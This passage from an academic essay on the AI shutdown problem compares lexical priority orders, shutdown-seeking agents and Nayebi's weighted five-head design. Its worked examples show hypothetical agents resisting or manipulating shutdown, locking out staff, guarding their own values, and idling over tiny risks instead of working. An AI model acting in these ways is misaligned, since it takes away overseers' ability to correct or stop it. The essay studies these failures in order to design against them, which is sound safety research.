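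The robot may well leave its switch alone in this setting, but it does so because it is uncertain about the task, and a robot with no compliance tier would behave the same way. Adding the tier can make things worse. Suppose that tier 1 counts violations and that a shutdown fails with probability d. If the robot waits, the human presses the switch with probability 0.25, so tier 1 is worth −0.25d. If the robot acts before she can press it, there is no command to violate and tier 1 is worth 0. The robot therefore acts at once. The human loses about 5 points of expected value and her chance to stop the robot, because the robot is avoiding a risk of disobeying her that may be as small as one in a trillion.

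## Which other lexical orders keep the incentive, and which remove it?

Two lexical orders remove the incentive in the running example. One is a manipulation-first order, which counts the agent's own choices of Prevent or Cause as violations. The other penalises any change from the probability that the button is pressed if the agent chooses Leave. Orders that put the button's status first keep the incentive, and so do orders that put the task first and use leaving the button alone only to break ties. The lists and numbers below are original calculations.

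### The button's status first

As the earlier calculations showed, an agent that ranks an unpressed button above its task chooses Prevent however much this sets back the task, and one that ranks a pressed button above its task chooses Cause on the same terms. A designer could accidentally put an unpressed button first, for example by telling a system that routes emergency calls to stay online above all else.

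Both orders meet all six conditions of the First Theorem, which correctly predicts both choices.

Changing the scores for a pressed and an unpressed button doesn't remove the incentive, because Leave's probability of a press is still between those of Prevent and Cause, so Leave can't score higher than both.

### Agents that seek shutdown

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building AI systems whose only final goal is to shut down. Such an agent has a shutdown tier but no task tier. To get useful work from it, people block its access to shutdown until it has done what they want. For example, they could keep the shutdown button in a safe that opens only with a cryptographic code, and offer the agent access in exchange for completed tasks.

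They give three reasons for wanting such an agent:

- Shutdown is easier to specify than a goal such as human flourishing. Designers could define it as computing use falling below a threshold, and could reward the agent in training each time it presses a shutdown button.
- The agent is less likely to go to extremes to make sure it has succeeded. An agent that wants to make at least a thousand paperclips can never be certain that it has made them, so it may keep using resources to make and check more. An agent that has shut down can't do this.
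- The goal works as a tripwire. If the agent learns to hack, it will open the safe and shut down, rather than use its new skill against people.

Soares and colleagues objected that the agent will manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson accept that it may try, for instance by producing disturbing pictures when people have asked for cute ones. But they think designers can learn from such failures, because the agent ends up switched off. To make doing the work the better route to shutdown, designers could then change the next agent's environment so that misbehaviour leads only to a slow shutdown, which leaves the agent with too little computing power to keep manipulating anyone.

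This defence depends on getting the probabilities right. If doing the work leads to shutdown with probability 0.95 and frightening people leads to it with probability 0.96, an agent that only wants to shut down will frighten people. It gives no weight to the harm or to the unfinished work. Adding the task as a second tier would matter only if the two probabilities were exactly equal.

The same is true of a worry that Goldstein and Robinson discuss. An agent might fear that if its attempt to shut itself down fails, people will stop it from trying again, so it might disempower them first. Goldstein and Robinson reply that people might block an agent that tried to disempower them, so a simple attempt at shutdown is more reliable. If they are right, the agent will make the simple attempt. But if disempowering people first raised the chance of shutdown even slightly, the agent would do that instead.

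Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that utility indifference, the technique built on Armstrong's correcting term, has the advantage of avoiding manipulation. But they prefer shutdown-seeking because they think it would be much harder to train an agent to balance its goals as precisely as utility indifference requires. Their proposal therefore gives up the part of Thornley's second requirement that says the agent must not try to cause a press.

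### Leaving the button alone as a tie-breaker

A more cautious designer might put the task first and add a second tier that deducts a point for choosing Prevent or Cause. This agent still chooses Prevent whenever the cost is below 4, as shown in the discussion of Pareto Indifference. At a cost of exactly 4, Prevent and Leave tie on the task, so the second-tier deduction leads the agent to choose Leave.

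This order violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, a condition of the First Theorem, but that only removes one proof that an agent will manipulate its button.

The tie-breaker helps when the button makes no difference to the task. For example, the fact-discovering agent now chooses Leave in the 6 cases where it was indifferent between Prevent, Leave and Cause. But if Prevent added even a one-in-a-trillion chance of discovering another fact, that would break the tie on tier 1 and the agent would choose Prevent.

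### Manipulation first

Swapping these tiers gives the manipulation-first order. Leave has the list (0, 5), Prevent has (−1, 9) and Cause has (−1, 1). The agent chooses Leave, however much the task is worth. If the task were worth 10,000, the agent would still choose (0, 5,000) over (−1, 9,000).

This order also breaks Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. The table shows what the agent expects after Leave and after Prevent, depending on whether people press the button.

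| | Button unpressed | Button pressed |
|---|---|---|
| After Leave | (0, 10) | (0, 0) |
| After Prevent | (−1, 10) | (−1, 0) |

In each row, the agent prefers that the button stay unpressed. But it would rather shut down after leaving the button alone than keep running after manipulating it, because (0, 0) ranks above (−1, 10).

The proof of the First Theorem needs the agent to be indifferent between the two entries in each column. Without that indifference, the proof fails at the step that replaces a history containing Leave with one containing Prevent. The agent would still prefer a lower probability of a press if its own history stayed the same. A 0.1 chance of a press after Leave would have the list (0, 9), which beats (0, 5), as Better Chances requires. But none of the agent's actions offers (0, 9), because the agent can get the lower probability only by choosing Prevent, which changes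 the list to (−1, 9).

The agent therefore still prefers to keep running. If a storm damaged the button and made a press less likely, the agent would prefer that outcome to one in which the button still worked. The Second Theorem still applies to the agent, because its preferences are complete and transitive. If its second tier counts facts, it has a preference in 30 of the 36 pairs of short and long trajectories, as it would without the first tier. The manipulation-first order doesn't change these preferences, but it stops the agent from acting on them by choosing Prevent or Cause.

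This order's first tier depends only on what the agent chooses. Choosing Leave scores 0 whether or not people press the button, and whether or not the switch works. So unlike the compliance-first orders that score results, this order doesn't give the agent an unlimited incentive to avoid failed shutdowns.

The order doesn't by itself make the agent obey a press. This doesn't matter in Thornley's setting, where a press shuts the agent down automatically. If the agent could refuse, tier 1 would also have to count a refusal as a violation. Leave would still score 0, because the agent would predict that it would obey.

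The agent can still use forms of influence that tier 1 does not count as manipulation, as in the earlier decoy button case. Thornley adds that an agent could hide behaviour it expects people to dislike, or get other agents to block the button.

### Penalising any change in the probability of a press

A designer could penalise an action's effect on the probability of a press instead of listing forbidden methods. Suppose tier 1 deducts the absolute difference between that probability after the agent's action and after Leave. Prevent and Cause each change the probability by 0.4, so their lists are (−0.4, 9) and (−0.4, 1). Leave has (0, 5), and the agent chooses it however much the task is worth.

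For this to be a lexical order, the penalty must apply to the action. Every trajectory in which the agent chose Prevent in this state then loses 0.4, whether or not people went on to press the button. The agent therefore prefers an otherwise identical trajectory with Leave. Like the manipulation-first order, this order escapes the First Theorem by violating Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

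Scoring each lottery by how far its probability of a press is from 0.5 gives a different rule. A certain press and a certain non-press would each lose 0.5, so the agent would prefer the non-press for the sake of the task. Yet it would rank an even chance of the two, (0, 5), above a 0.9 chance of the non-press, (−0.4, 9), which violates Better Chances. Tier 1 is also no longer an expected value, so the ranking is not a lexical order in the sense used so far.

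A penalty on changes can cover methods nobody has thought of. If the agent expects a decoy button to lower the probability of a press to 0.1, building one incurs a penalty of 0.4 even if the designer never considered decoys. But the agent applies the penalty using its own beliefs, so it won't avoid effects it fails to predict.

The two orders can also disagree when every option affects whether people press the button. Suppose people ask the agent whether they should press it. Saying "no" would lower the probability of a press from 0.5 to 0.1, saying "yes" would raise it to 0.9, and staying silent would lower it to 0.4. If all three count as manipulation, they tie at −1 under the manipulation-first order, and the agent says "no" because that best serves the task. Under the change penalty, the agent stays silent because silence has the smallest penalty, 0.1.

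The designer also has to choose when to measure the baseline. Suppose the agent's earlier work alarmed people and raised the probability of a press from 0.5 to 0.6. If the baseline stays at 0.5, leaving the button alone loses 0.1, whereas reassuring people until the probability returns to 0.5 loses nothing. The agent will then give up any amount of task value to talk people out of pressing. This incentive disappears if the baseline is always the probability that would result from leaving the button alone from now on.

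### Now, over time, or keeping the button working

"Put not manipulating the button first" could mean that the agent should not manipulate the button now, or that it should do so as few times as possible over its whole existence. A designer might also give first priority to keeping the button working. These rules can lead to very different behaviour.

The first two agree if the agent can always choose Leave and expects its preferences to stay the same. It then predicts that it will never manipulate the button, so it has no future violations to prevent. But suppose engineers plan to install an update tomorrow that puts the task first, and the agent expects the updated version to choose Prevent twice. If the agent gets people to press the button today, nobody will install the update.

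| What tier 1 counts | Leave today | Cause today | Agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation now | 0 | −1 | Leave |
| All manipulation, including by the updated version | −2 | −1 | Cause |

An agent that minimises its manipulations over time will therefore manipulate the button once to avoid manipulating it twice, and will give up any amount of task value to do so.

An agent whose tier 1 counts only its current action has a different weakness. Today it ranks tomorrow's actions by the task alone, so it wants to choose Prevent tomorrow (worth 9) rather than Leave (worth 5). But it predicts that it will choose Leave, because tier 1 will count that action by then. If it can delete tier 1 today, and the deletion doesn't count as manipulation, it will give up as much as 4 in task value to do so. The designer could count any preparation for later manipulation as manipulation now, but tier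 1 would then have to recognise such preparations.

An agent that minimises manipulation over time has the opposite incentive, to protect its first tier. Other kinds of agent can acquire similar incentives. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* finds that a utility-maximising agent with an added safety layer gains an incentive to protect key elements of that layer. Goldstein and Robinson say that a shutdown-seeking agent may resist people who try to remove its shutdown goal, because without the goal it would be less likely to shut down. Such protection helps against hackers, but it could also stop the owners from correcting a badly designed tier.

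If tier 1 is the probability that the button works, the agent won't disable the button, but it may still try to stop people from pressing it. If Prevent means persuading people not to press, the button works equally well after Prevent, Leave and Cause, so all three tie on tier 1 and the agent will give up as much as 4 to choose Prevent. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, likewise penalises changes in the probability that the switch works, which is different from the probability that people press it.

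This version also lets the agent give up any amount of task value to guard the button. Suppose maintenance staff have a 1 per cent chance of damaging it, and the agent can reduce this to 0.1 per cent by giving up 1,000 units of task value to lock them out. Doing nothing has the list (0.99, 5), and locking them out has (0.999, −995), so the agent locks them out. It would do the same to engineers who came to replace the button with a better one, if it thought they might break it. The button might even be safest where nobody can reach it. A designer can rule that out by requiring the button to stay within people's control, but the agent could still give up any amount of task value to keep some people away from it so that others can use it.

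### Agents that respect requests

If Thorstad's objection to the First Theorem is right, agents that respect shutdown requests would violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation even without a special tier for manipulation. His argument relies on the difference between unconditional and conditional preferences. An agent may prefer running to shutting down, yet prefer shutting down if someone has asked it to.

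He also cites evidence that some apparent resistance comes from unclear requests. After Schlatter and colleagues reported that language models were resisting shutdown, DeepMind's interpretability team tested three leading models with clearer instructions. The resistance disappeared when the team told the models how to let the shutdown happen, and also when it explained that a more capable system would replace the models. This supports Thorstad's view of how these models respond to a clear request, but it doesn't show what an agent will do before anyone makes such a request.

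We can turn his idea into a lexical order whose first tier deducts a point for manipulation only after a request. For simplicity, suppose a request doesn't change the probabilities in the running example. After a request, the lists are the same as in the manipulation-first order, so the agent chooses Leave and expects 5 from the task. Without a request, all three actions tie on tier 1, so it chooses Prevent and expects 9.

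The agent therefore has a reason to discourage requests. If it can cut the chance of a request from 0.5 to 0.1, its expected task value rises from 7 to 8.6, so it will give up as much as 1.6 in task value to do so. Thorstad's own version of the shutdown problem requires that agents not try to prevent requests in the circumstances that matter. To meet this requirement, an agent has to care about people's ability to make requests as well as obeying the ones they make.

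Thornley would reply that we can't assume that agents will respect requests. Human preferences are complex, and the engineers who train AI systems know little about what goes on inside them. He mentions systems that have threatened to "ruin" a user and encouraged suicide. He argues that our confidence that an agent won't manipulate its shutdown button can be no higher than our confidence that it breaks at least one condition of his theorems. Evidence that agents respect requests would raise that limit, but developers would still need that evidence. Thorstad answers that an agent that doesn't do everything we want may still care enough about our wishes to avoid causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

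Thorstad is right that the First Theorem doesn't show that an agent will resist a request it cares about. But the tie-breaker order shows that an agent can violate the indifference condition and still have an incentive to resist. An agent that subtracts 3 points for resisting a request will still resist when doing so gains it 4. To remove the incentive, respect for requests has to outweigh whatever the agent could gain by resisting. Strict priority guarantees this for every kind of resistance that tier 1 counts.

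### The orders compared

The table shows what each order does in the running example. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation is the only First Theorem condition that any of these orders breaks, and the last column shows whether each order breaks it.

| Order | Prevent | Leave | Cause | Agent chooses | Price | Condition fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpressed button, then task | (0.9, 9) | (0.5, 5) | (0.1, 1) | Prevent | No limit | No |
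| Pressed button, then task | (0.1, 9) | (0.5, 5) | (0.9, 1) | Cause | No limit | No |
| Task, then leaving the button alone | (9, −1) | (5, 0) | (1, −1) | Prevent | Anything below 4 | Yes |
| Working button, then task (manipulation by persuasion) | (1, 9) | (1, 5) | (1, 1) | Prevent | 4 | No |
| Respect for requests, then task (no request) | (0, 9) | (0, 5) | (0, 1) | Prevent | 4 | No |
| Respect for requests, then task (after a request) | (−1, 9) | (0, 5) | (−1, 1) | Leave | Never manipulates | Yes |
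| Manipulation first, then task | (−1, 9) | (0, 5) | (−1, 1) | Leave | Never manipulates | Yes |
| Change penalty, then task | (−0.4, 9) | (0, 5) | (−0.4, 1) | Leave | Never manipulates | Yes |

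## What does strict priority add to a large finite penalty?

Strict priority keeps an agent from manipulating its shutdown button no matter how much it could gain, whereas a finite penalty works only up to some gain. If a designer can cap the gain in advance, strict priority adds nothing to a large enough penalty. Neither helps if the penalty measures the wrong thing. Nayebi's design for corrigible agents illustrates these points because it is called lexicographic but uses finite weights. The numerical examples below and the checks of Nayebi's conditions are original.

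### How large a penalty has to be

In the running example, Prevent's expected task value is 4 higher than Leave's. If an agent with a single utility function subtracts 5 for each attempt at manipulation, it expects 4 from Prevent, −4 from Cause and 5 from Leave, so it chooses Leave. Any penalty above 4 leads to the same choice. Like an agent with the manipulation-first order, this agent escapes the First Theorem by violating Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

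The table shows how penalties of different sizes hold up as the task becomes more valuable.

| Task value | Gain from Prevent | Penalty of 5 | Penalty of 50 | Penalty of 500 | Strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | Leave | Leave | Leave | Leave |
| 100 | 40 | Prevent | Leave | Leave | Leave |
| 1,000 | 400 | Prevent | Prevent | Leave | Leave |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | Prevent | Prevent | Prevent | Leave |

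The result in the last column resolves Thornley's worry that an aversion to manipulation might be too weak, but only for an agent known to have a strict priority. Thornley points out that nobody understands AI systems well enough to measure how strong their aversions are, and good behaviour in training isn't enough to tell. If every training task is like the one in the first row, all four agents always choose Leave in training and differ only when they face a more valuable task in deployment.

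Suppose instead that the total task value always lies between 0 and some maximum, M. No action can then raise the expected task value by more than M, so a penalty above M for choosing Prevent or Cause outweighs any possible gain. One such penalty is enough for all of the infinitely many shutdown-influencing states, whatever the probabilities, because it applies in full whenever the agent chooses to manipulate.

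The same limit works for a penalty on changes in the probability of a press. If the agent changes the probability by r, its expected task value rises by at most rM, so a penalty of more than M per unit of probability always outweighs the gain. In the running example, M is 10, and a change of 0.4 gains the agent 4.

The penalty M has to cover the total value of everything the agent could achieve by staying on. Capping the value of each task isn't enough if the agent can keep doing more tasks, which is why the compliance bonus that Benavoli and colleagues considered had to grow with the number of tasks. Strict priority is useful when that total has no maximum, or when nobody knows what the maximum is.

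### An argument against a single reward

Nayebi uses five criteria paraphrased from Soares and colleagues. Four are the requirements of the shutdown problem, with the bans on preventing and causing a button press listed separately. The fifth is that any agents the agent builds must also respect shutdown commands.

Nayebi's Proposition 1 states that no agent that maximises a single stream of reward can meet all five criteria in every environment with these features:

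- a shutdown action, after which the agent's reward is 0 forever;
- a "rewire" action, which permanently replaces the agent's rewards with a constant more than twice as high as any ordinary reward;
- catastrophic states, which people consider bad but which give the agent a positive reward.

Nayebi's proof covers three cases. The agent won't shut down if it expects a positive reward from carrying on. It will rewire itself whenever it can, because no other action gives it as much reward. And it will cause a catastrophe if that is the only way to get some very valuable resource.

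Nayebi concludes that designers should split the reward into separate parts and rank them, but Nayebi's design adds the parts into a single number. If a rewire action replaced that number with a constant more than twice its maximum, the agent would rewire itself too. This doesn't happen in Nayebi's single-round game because the game has no such action.

Strict priority wouldn't solve the rewiring problem either. If rewiring also raised the agent's score in tier 1, an agent that valued the new score would rewire itself. To avoid this, the agent has to judge a change to its rewards by its current rewards, which an agent with a single utility function can also do. The February 2026 version of the paper takes a step in this direction by penalising the agent for changing its own values.

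### Five heads and their weights

The setting is a version of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game in which the assistant and the human may each know things the other doesn't. The assistant can also send the human a message before choosing whether to act immediately, switch itself off or wait for her decision.

The assistant's utility is a weighted sum of five scores, which Nayebi calls heads.

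| Head | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off | −1 to 1 |
| Switch access | Minus the change in the probability that the switch works | −1 to 0 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if everything the assistant says is true, −1 otherwise | −1 to 1 |
| Caution | Minus the average change in a set of other quantities | −1 to 0 |
| Task | The ordinary reward for the task | −B to B |

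The second and fourth heads compare what the assistant expects after its action with what it would expect if it did nothing for one step. The design builds on attainable utility preservation, a method that penalises an agent for changing what it could achieve under a range of other goals.

The weights, α₁ to α₅, go down from the first head to the last. They also have to satisfy three conditions, where c is the size of the smallest nonzero penalty in the caution head:

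- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₄ > (2B/c)α₅

If the weights meet these conditions, an assistant that maximises the sum will always wait, keep the switch working, tell the truth and minimise its impact (Theorem 1). It will do the task as well as it can within those limits.

The proof takes a policy that sometimes makes a bad choice, replaces that choice with a good one, and shows that the total goes up even if every other head worsens as much as possible. For example, let B = 1 and c = 0.5, and let the weights be 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1.

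| Swap | Gain | Largest possible loss | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting instead of acting at once or switching off | 2 × 10 = 20 | 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 | 1 |
| Telling the truth instead of lying | 2 × 6 = 12 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 5 |
| Avoiding the smallest impact | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

All three margins are positive, so the theorem applies.

If the task reward could instead range from −100 to 100, the possible loss on the task would rise from 2 to 200. The weight on caution would then have to be above 400, and the three weights above it would have to rise too. For example, weights of 703, 403, 402, 401 and 1 would be enough. The penalties of 5, 50 and 500 have the same problem. Nayebi's agent is safe because its designer knows B and sets the weights to match.

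The third condition has the same form as the earlier rule for replacing strict priority with a large weight. It can fail in the same way, because no weight on caution is large enough if the assistant's impact can be arbitrarily small.

Nayebi suggests two remedies. The first is to round every impact up to the next multiple of a fixed step. This works because even the slightest impact then counts as a full step. If the step is 0.1 and B = 1, any weight above 20 satisfies the condition. The second is to ignore impacts below a threshold and penalise only the excess. This doesn't solve the problem if impacts vary continuously, since an impact just above the threshold still has a penalty close to zero.

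### What the weighted sum leaves open

Nayebi acknowledges that the design combines the heads linearly, but says that the gaps between the weights "enforce lexicography". The gaps do this only for the choices the game offers. The assistant maximises the expected value of a single number, so its preferences satisfy continuity. With the weights above, it ranks some options differently from a lexical order.

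Suppose the assistant can either tell a lie that does not affect the switch, or tell the truth in a way that lowers the probability that the switch works by 0.1. The two options are otherwise the same.

| Option | Switch access | Truthfulness | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 0 | −1 | −6 |
| Truth | −0.1 | 1 | 5.2 |

The assistant would choose the lie under a lexical order, which ranks switch access above truthfulness, but the truth under the weighted sum. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because waiting never damages the switch in the single-round game, so the assistant never has to make this choice there. For the same reason, the proof doesn't use the weight on switch access.

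The deference head is the main reason the assistant waits. Like the first tier of the manipulation-first order, it scores the assistant's own choice and so violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. The assistant gets its point for waiting whatever the human then decides, so it waits even if she is likely to make a mistake. The robot in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game waits only if it expects the human to use the switch well enough.

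But the assistant can still influence the human's decision. After maximising the first four heads, it picks whichever of the true messages with the least impact is best for the task. Nayebi's formula for this step includes the probability that the human will let the assistant go ahead after hearing the message.

Suppose the task is worth 1 if it goes ahead and 0 if the human stops it. She will stop the task with probability 0.5 if the assistant says nothing and 0.1 if the assistant tells her a true, reassuring fact. If neither option has any measured impact, the assistant chooses what Thornley calls Prevent. It tells her the fact, because this raises the expected task value from 0.5 to 0.9, and it keeps quiet about any alarming facts.

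Nayebi says the caution head blocks true statements that mislead people towards irreversible outcomes. Whether it blocks this one depends on which quantities it tracks. One suggested quantity is the chance that the assistant could be off within one step, and Nayebi says tracking it penalises any change in the probability of a press. But the formula uses the highest chance that any behaviour by the people around the assistant could produce. That chance stays at 1 as long as they can reach a working switch, even if the assistant has persuaded them never to use it. A caution head that tracks this quantity would therefore not penalise the persuasion, and giving it strict priority would make no difference. This is Thornley's other worry, that an aversion may not be general enough.

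Deference also doesn't ensure that the assistant does any good. In one of Nayebi's examples, carrying out the task is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1, but the human always approves. An assistant that meets all the single-round criteria then produces −2. Nayebi therefore also assumes vigilance and caution in Carey and Everitt's sense. Carey and Everitt point out that their conditions still allow some manipulation. For instance, an agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as they were better off overall.

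### Errors in learning the heads

Theorem 2 covers an assistant that has learned its heads and weights imperfectly. It limits the probability of a failure, meaning that the assistant acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an avoidable impact. The limit is

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (planning error + 4 × model error),

where Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ are the three margins. The planning error is how far the assistant falls short of the best achievable value of the true weighted sum, and the model error is the most by which the learned sum can differ from the true one.

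In the example, the margins are 1, 5 and 0.5, so the first factor is 1 + 0.2 + 2 = 3.2. If both errors are 0.01, the probability of failure is at most 3.2 × 0.05 = 0.16.

If we multiply the four safety weights by 10 and leave the task weight at 1, the margins become 28, 68 and 23. The limit would fall to about 0.005 if the model error stayed at 0.01, but the error grows too, because any mistake in a safety head counts in proportion to its weight.

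Suppose each safety head can be wrong by up to δ and the rest of the model is exact. With the original weights, the model error can reach (10 + 8 + 6 + 5)δ = 29δ, which adds about 371δ to the limit on the probability of failure. With the larger weights, the error adds about 109δ. Increasing the weights further in the same proportions never brings the added amount below about 102δ, because larger weights make it harder for the task to override safety but don't correct errors in measuring safety.

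The theorem assumes a limit on the error for every possible history, but the paper's abstract says that the results hold when the assistant learns each head to a given mean-squared error, which is an average. A learned head could be accurate on average and still be badly wrong in the rare situations that worry Thornley, such as when the assistant discovers a new way to get round the switch.

Nayebi also considers hacked agents, and proves that no algorithm can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the criteria. Nayebi therefore proposes testing agents over a limited number of steps. In the proof from an earlier version of the paper, the tester declares an agent safe if the estimated probability of a violation is below 1/4, so an agent that misbehaved in one run in ten could pass. More runs would allow a stricter threshold, but no finite number of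 runs could show that the probability was exactly zero.

### Patience again

Theorem 3 extends the results to games with several rounds, in which the assistant can also create other agents that inherit its values. The assistant adds up its scores over the rounds, multiplying each score by a discount factor, γ, once for every round it has to wait, so a higher γ means a more patient assistant.

The theorem requires each of the three margins to be larger than

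2B_max × γ/(1 − γ),

where B_max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅ is a limit on the size of the score in any one round. The reason for this condition is that a better choice now can change everything that happens later. The proof allows for the worst case, in which every later round goes as badly as possible after the good choice and as well as possible after the bad one.

The latest version of the paper keeps this condition, and it is very restrictive. The third margin is cα₄ − 2Bα₅, which is less than α₄ because c is at most 1. And B_max is more than 4α₄, because α₁, α₂ and α₃ are all larger than α₄. The condition therefore implies that

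α₄ > 8α₄ × γ/(1 − γ),

and so γ must be below 1/9. The condition on the first margin forces α₁ well above α₃, which lowers the limit to 1/11. In the example, where the smallest margin is 0.5 and B_max is 30, γ has to be below 1/121.

Nayebi's proof in the earlier version gives a much higher limit, 1/3 when c = 1. It relies on the claim that raising α₄ increases the third margin faster than it increases the other side of the condition. But α₄ has to stay below α₁, α₂ and α₃, so these have to rise too, and all of them count towards B_max.

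For more patient assistants, Nayebi recommends clipping the rewards. Suppose the designer limits each round's score to between −K and K. This reduces B_max to K, but each margin is a guaranteed difference between two scores, so it can't be more than 2K. The condition then requires 2K > 2Kγ/(1 − γ), which holds only if γ is below 1/2.

Thornley's low standard of usefulness for the fact-discovering agent is that it prefers 101 facts at the next timestep to 50 now, which requires a γ above 50/101, or about 0.495. With γ at 1/9, the 101 facts would be worth only about 11 facts now. The theorem's unclipped version therefore covers only agents too impatient to meet Thornley's standard, and clipping could at best raise the limit on γ to barely above 0.495.

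Theorem 3 also guarantees that the human will benefit on balance if the errors are small enough. But Nayebi notes that this guarantee is vacuous unless g, the lowest expected task reward in any safe round, is at least B. B is also the highest possible reward, so g can at most equal B, and then the formula allows no error. The guarantee therefore applies only to an error-free assistant that earns the maximum reward in every round.

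### Staying on in order to defer

The condition on γ is sufficient for the result but may not be necessary, so an assistant too patient for Theorem 3 might still behave well. However, the deference head gives a patient assistant a reason to resist shutdown. The assistant earns a point in each round in which it waits. After it shuts down, it makes no more choices and, by Nayebi's definition, earns 0. It can therefore earn more points for deference by staying on.

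Suppose the human is about to switch the assistant off. If the assistant acts at once, it will finish the job before she can stop it, and she will then let it continue for ten more rounds. Let γ = 0.9, and ignore the task. With weights of 10, 8, 6 and 5, the assistant loses at most 33 points by acting at once (20 for deference, 8 for switch access and 5 for caution). But by waiting in each of the next ten rounds, it gains deference points worth about 59 now. It therefore acts at once and avoids the shutdown.

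Strict priority doesn't help. Suppose tier 1 contains only the discounted total for deference, and everything else ranks below it. If the assistant waits and the human switches it off, it scores 1 in tier 1. If it acts at once and then waits in ten later rounds, it scores about 4.9, which is −1 for acting plus 5.9 for the later waits. It therefore acts at once, and because deference is in tier 1, no loss on the task could change that choice.

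A designer could remove this incentive by also awarding the point in every round after a shutdown that the human ordered. Waiting would then score about 6.9, against 4.9 for acting at once, so the assistant would let her switch it off. This repair changes only what the deference head measures, and it works with either a finite weight or strict priority.

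## Does a lexical agent that leaves its button alone remain useful?

A lexical agent that leaves its button alone stays useful only if many of its options tie exactly on tier 1, because it considers its task only to break ties. In the running example, the agent has some certainty about tier 1 because it knows whether it is choosing Prevent, Leave or Cause. But in practice, almost anything an agent does might affect whether people press the button. If every option has a slightly different risk of counting as manipulation, the agent minimises that risk and never considers the task. It then fails the third requirement of the shutdown problem, competence.

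A designer can restore the ties by letting the agent ignore small risks, but this makes the agent's preferences less coherent and lets the risks add up. The designer can instead score only acts that the agent can identify with certainty, but then tier 1 covers less. The shutdown examples that follow are original.

### When no two plans tie

Suppose tier 1 deducts a point for manipulation, and the agent must choose between two plans. It could do almost nothing, with a 0.000001 chance that its silence misleads someone who is deciding whether to press the button. Or it could do valuable work, with a 0.000002 chance that something it writes misleads someone.

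| Plan | Risk of manipulation | Task value | List of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0.000001 | 0 | (−0.000001, 0) |
| Productive | 0.000002 | 1,000 | (−0.000002, 1,000) |

The agent chooses the idle plan, and would still choose it if the productive plan were worth a billion. Exact ties will be rare, because two risk estimates based on evidence will nearly always differ, if only in the tenth decimal place.

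An order that penalises changes in the probability of a press has the same problem. People are less likely to switch off an agent that works well. If finishing a report lowers the probability of a press by one in a billion, and leaving it unfinished has no effect, the agent leaves it unfinished.

The agent can still act. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* describes a doctor who must choose between three medicines for a fatal disease. All three cure it, but their chances of killing the patient are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. A lexical order correctly picks the third. But like the coffee-fetching robot that Benavoli and colleagues describe, an agent with this order would refuse even a short drive to buy a friend headache pills, in case it killed someone on the way.

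### Strict prohibitions in moral philosophy

Moral theories that forbid certain acts whatever the consequences face the same difficulty. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, illustrate it with a skier who is endangering several people's lives, perhaps unintentionally. If it is always wrong to kill someone who poses a threat unintentionally, how sure must a rescuer be that the threat is intentional before killing the skier?

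Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the problem to every theory that gives one consideration strict priority over another. He considers three answers and rejects them all:

- Any chance of a violation rules an act out. Since almost any act might break a promise one has forgotten, an absolute duty to keep promises would then forbid everything.
- Only certainty rules an act out. The prohibition would then almost never apply.
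- A chance above some threshold rules an act out. Two acts could then each be permissible, whether or not one did the other, while doing both was forbidden.

His main example is a ban on punishing the innocent. If courts require absolute certainty, they can't convict anyone. If they accept less, they will almost certainly punish some innocent people over many trials.

Thresholds also look arbitrary. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney asks why a 0.27 chance of breaking a promise should be acceptable when a 0.28 chance is forbidden. He derives a threshold from stochastic dominance, a principle that rejects an option if another is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. In his example, someone has tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Keeping a promise counts as infinitely good and breaking one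 as infinitely bad. Helping then dominates going to the game exactly when the chance that he promised is at least 0.5.

This threshold is far too high for a shutdown button because it would let an agent accept a 49 per cent chance of manipulating the button. The threshold also depends on giving infinite credit for keeping the promise. If tier 1 gives 0 for leaving the button alone and −1 for manipulating it, a safe plan dominates a more productive one only when the productive plan is certain to involve manipulation.

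### Ignoring small differences

Let e be a small risk, such as 0.001. One repair is to have the agent ignore any difference in risk smaller than e and choose by the task instead. Consider three plans:

| Plan | Risk of manipulation | Task value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.6e | 1 |
| C | 1.2e | 2 |

The agent prefers B to A, because their risks differ by only 0.6e and B is better for the task. It prefers C to B for the same reason. But the risks of A and C differ by 1.2e, so it prefers A to C. These preferences form a cycle, which violates Transitivity, and whichever plan the agent picks, it prefers another.

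Circular preferences can make the agent lose task value. Suppose it has plan A and must give up 0.1 units of task value each time it switches plans. It will switch to B, then to C, then back to A, and end up with 0.3 units less than it started with.

The rule also doesn't limit the total risk. An agent that improves its plan in small steps, comparing each version only with the last, could accept an extra 0.6e of risk at every step. If e is 0.001, a thousand steps would raise the risk from 0 to 0.6.

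### Treating small risks as zero

Another repair treats any risk up to e as full compliance and counts larger risks at their actual size. This avoids circular preferences, because each plan has a fixed score on tier 1. But it violates Better Chances, the condition that an agent prefers a higher chance of the better of two lotteries.

Let X have no risk and a task value of 0, and let Y have a risk of 2e and a task value of 10.

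| Lottery | Actual risk | Risk the agent counts | Task value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% X, 10% Y | 0.2e | 0 | 1 |
| 50% X, 50% Y | e | 0 | 5 |
| Y | 2e | 2e | 10 |

The agent prefers X to Y, yet it prefers the even mix of the two to the mix with a 90 per cent chance of X. It also prefers the even mix to getting X for certain.

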